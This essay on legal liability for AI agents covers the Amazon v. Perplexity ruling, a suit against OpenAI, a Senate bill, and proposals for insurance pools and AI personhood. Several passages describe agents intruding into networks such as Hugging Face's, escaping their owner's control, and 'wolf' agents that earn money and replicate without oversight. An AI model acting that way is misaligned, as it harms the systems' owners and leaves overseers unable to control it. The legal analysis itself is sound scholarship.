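American courts can attribute an employee's intent to the employer. If a sales manager hacks a rival to win a contract for his firm, the firm may be guilty too. If the firm gives his job to an AI agent, courts no longer have any legally recognised intent to attribute to the firm. The same intrusion could then be harder to prosecute, although the firm may have gained just as much from it.

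A federal appeals court considered part of this problem in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, decided on 4 August 2026. Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, whose AI assistant can shop for the user. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the Amazon store. According to the National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*, Perplexity also chose not to send the signal that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon sued, and a lower court ordered Perplexity to stop while the case went on.

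According to a Reuters report on Stockopedia, Judge John Hinderaker asked at the June hearing, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" The court ruled without answering the question. The statute applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the judges noted that the word means a person. They called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the remaining question was whether Perplexity or the user had accessed Amazon's computers. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that the user was accessing Amazon's computers and lifted the order against Perplexity.

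So the person who typed "find me some batteries" accessed Amazon, and the company whose servers worked out how to navigate the site did not. This is an odd result if we want to know who controlled what happened. It depended on which machine connected to Amazon, and an assistant that visited the site directly from Perplexity's servers might well have led to the opposite result. In a comment at the end of *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), law professor Eric Goldman expects courts to look closely at how much a provider does for its users. A provider that does enough may legally count as the one who acted, but nobody yet knows how much that is.

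The ruling is also narrow. The judges found only that Amazon was unlikely to win on its hacking claims, and they left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other contexts, including for torts (civil wrongs such as negligence).

The court worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal charges for using such assistants. But treating the user as the one who gains access carries a similar risk. Arbel and colleagues imagine a man who taps "Yes" when an AI app offers to improve his internet connection. Three months later, FBI agents come to his door because the app's helpers have been routing his traffic through a defence contractor's network. If he is the one who accessed that network, his only protection is his lack of intent. Protecting him seems right, but unless some company was careless, the contractor may have nobody to hold liable.

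The July agents had no outside user, so if agents are tools, the person who gained access to Hugging Face's systems would most naturally be OpenAI, which was running them. Dickinson Wright reports that a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, arguing that the company can't escape the consequences by saying that "an AI did it". OpenAI is contesting the suit and points out that it published a technical report, slowed development and held back a model. These points concern how responsibly OpenAI behaved, and don't show that somebody else did the hacking. The suit still has to address the requirement, general in such laws, that people act knowingly.

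### A bill about what companies knew

On 1 October 2026 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would partly avoid the problem of intent. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* sets out its main terms, and despite that headline the liability would fall on people and companies:

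- An *operator* would be liable under the existing hacking statute for knowingly running an AI agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss.
- A *developer* would be liable, in civil and criminal law, for failing to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack.
- The federal attorney general and the states' attorneys general could sue to stop either of them.

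Taken literally, the first rule treats the agent itself as the reckless party. Recklessness normally means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, so a court would have to decide whether software can know anything, a question the bill could otherwise avoid. Hawley seems to have meant that companies should be liable for designing agents recklessly and users for deploying them recklessly, as he wrote in an article quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

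The developer's rule has the advantage that investigators can often establish from emails and test results what a company knew. But it might not separate careful developers from careless ones very well, because the makers of the strongest models test them for hacking ability and so will nearly always know about it. Each case will then depend on what counts as a reasonable safeguard. "Had reason to know" is also close to ordinary carelessness, which is a low standard for a law that Murphy says could send company heads to prison. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that participants at a 13 October panel warned against inferring a developer's criminal intent from an agent's unlawful act, but noted that some statutes require only recklessness.

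The bill was still not law on 9 November, when Dickinson Wright published its guide, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation.

Companies are trying to settle by contract who pays. Dickinson Wright describes a major AI provider whose updated terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* supports a similar idea, the Downstream Principle, which makes whoever accepts and uses another party's output responsible for doing so. The end user is then ultimately responsible for using the whole chain of services. This makes sense when the user can inspect what she is getting, but a dentist who buys an AI receptionist can't examine its weights, and product liability developed partly because buyers can't check the inside of what they buy. A contract also binds only those who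 sign it, so a stranger whose data leaked could still sue the provider.

### Dogs and wolves

Most of these rules assume that the victim can find an owner, an operator or a maker. Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center have proposed a scheme that also covers cases where the victim can't. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* calls it the "canine agentic framework" because it borrows from medieval English animal law. It sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can be held accountable for them.

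| | Someone answers for it | Nobody clearly does |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | *Pomeranian*: a city's advice chatbot | *Fox*: an open model that thousands of people have copied and changed |
| High risk | *Pit bull*: a system that ranks emergency patients | *Wolf*: agents that earn money and create more agents without human control |

In the researchers' comparison of AI agents to animals, New York's MyCity chatbot, which told business owners they could serve cheese a rat had nibbled, is a Pomeranian. The city has to correct it and compensate anyone it harms. Pit bulls need closer regulation. People mostly tolerate foxes, though someone who deliberately releases a malicious model could still be liable. The researchers want regulators to keep wolves away from anything dangerous, and Weinstock wants such systems to carry digital tags naming their owner and permissions. CBS News' *Consumers need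 protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* reports a related plan from Senator Mark Warner for a federal registry of trusted agents. These agents would also have to behave like fiduciaries, putting their users' interests first.

A regulator can apply the scheme without a theory of the AI system's mind. Its weakness is that an agent that escapes its owner's control may go from pit bull to wolf in an afternoon, faster than a dog could change category. The people most likely to release a wolf are also the least likely to tag it. Harvard Magazine gives the July agents as an example of the wolf scenario, but they had an owner that investigators could identify and that people have since sued, so they were more like escaped pit bulls. The distinction matters because a company would benefit if its agent counted as a wolf, and therefore as ownerless, whenever it caused harm.

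For AI wolves that nobody can trace, Weinstock suggests liability like a corporation's, with compensation from insurance pools funded by the industry or from government funds. The October panel discussed a similar idea based on the Price-Anderson Act, which provides insurance for American nuclear power. Insurance can pay a victim even when nobody has found a culprit. But insurers would struggle to set premiums for a technology that changes so quickly, and they could face many claims at once if systems from different companies share a weakness.

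### Arresting a ship

A court could also treat the AI system itself as the defendant. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* describes legal personality as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately. An AI system might be able to make contracts and face sanctions without being able to vote, and nobody would have to decide whether it was conscious. New Zealand did not have to claim that the Whanganui River could think when it made the river a legal person in 2017, in recognition of the local Māori people's relationship with it as an ancestor.

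The paper bases its model of liability on maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for damage it caused. The law allows this because the ship's owner may be abroad or hidden behind several companies. The paper's example is a hypothetical AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner has died. If the system harmed someone, a court could similarly seize its money or shut down its software.

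Making the program the defendant is a good solution if it has money and a court can reach it. A ship is valuable and hard to copy, so if it is seized, its owner will usually come to court to get it back. But a program can move its funds or leave a copy of itself in another country. If the program does have an owner, suing it instead may help him, since he could give it a tiny budget and let it take the blame. A legislature could guard against this by requiring insurance and keeping the owner liable as well.

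Under Arbel and colleagues' proposal for companies run by AI systems, a company's human owners could still be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented. In other cases, the company's own assets would be available to pay for the harm. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki wants to ban businesses run by algorithms because he thinks they would be useful mostly for crime.

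Idaho ruled out legal personhood for AI systems in 2022, as did Utah in 2024, and Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would do the same. The case for such bans is that they stop companies from shifting liability onto an AI system, and that courts have so far managed without AI personhood. The case against them is that they don't help anyone find a person to hold liable when a program has no owner, and they remove an option that a court might one day need. A ban also wouldn't by itself stop an AI system from running an ordinary company, because the company would be the legal person. Granting or denying AI systems legal personhood doesn't establish whether they are moral agents, since a river can be a legal person and, for much of history, the law denied many human beings that status.

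Law can therefore often assign liability even when the thing that caused the harm has no agency, but it has generally still needed people to bear the loss. When a court sells a ship, the owner loses it, and when an insurance pool pays, the money comes from the companies that fund it. The ownerless program comes closest to an exception, because its victim could receive money that no living person had to give up. Even then, someone who runs the servers would have to carry out the court's order. If the program's account was empty, the victim would depend on an insurance pool or on taxpayers, and she might be compensated without anyone being able to tell her why she was harmed.
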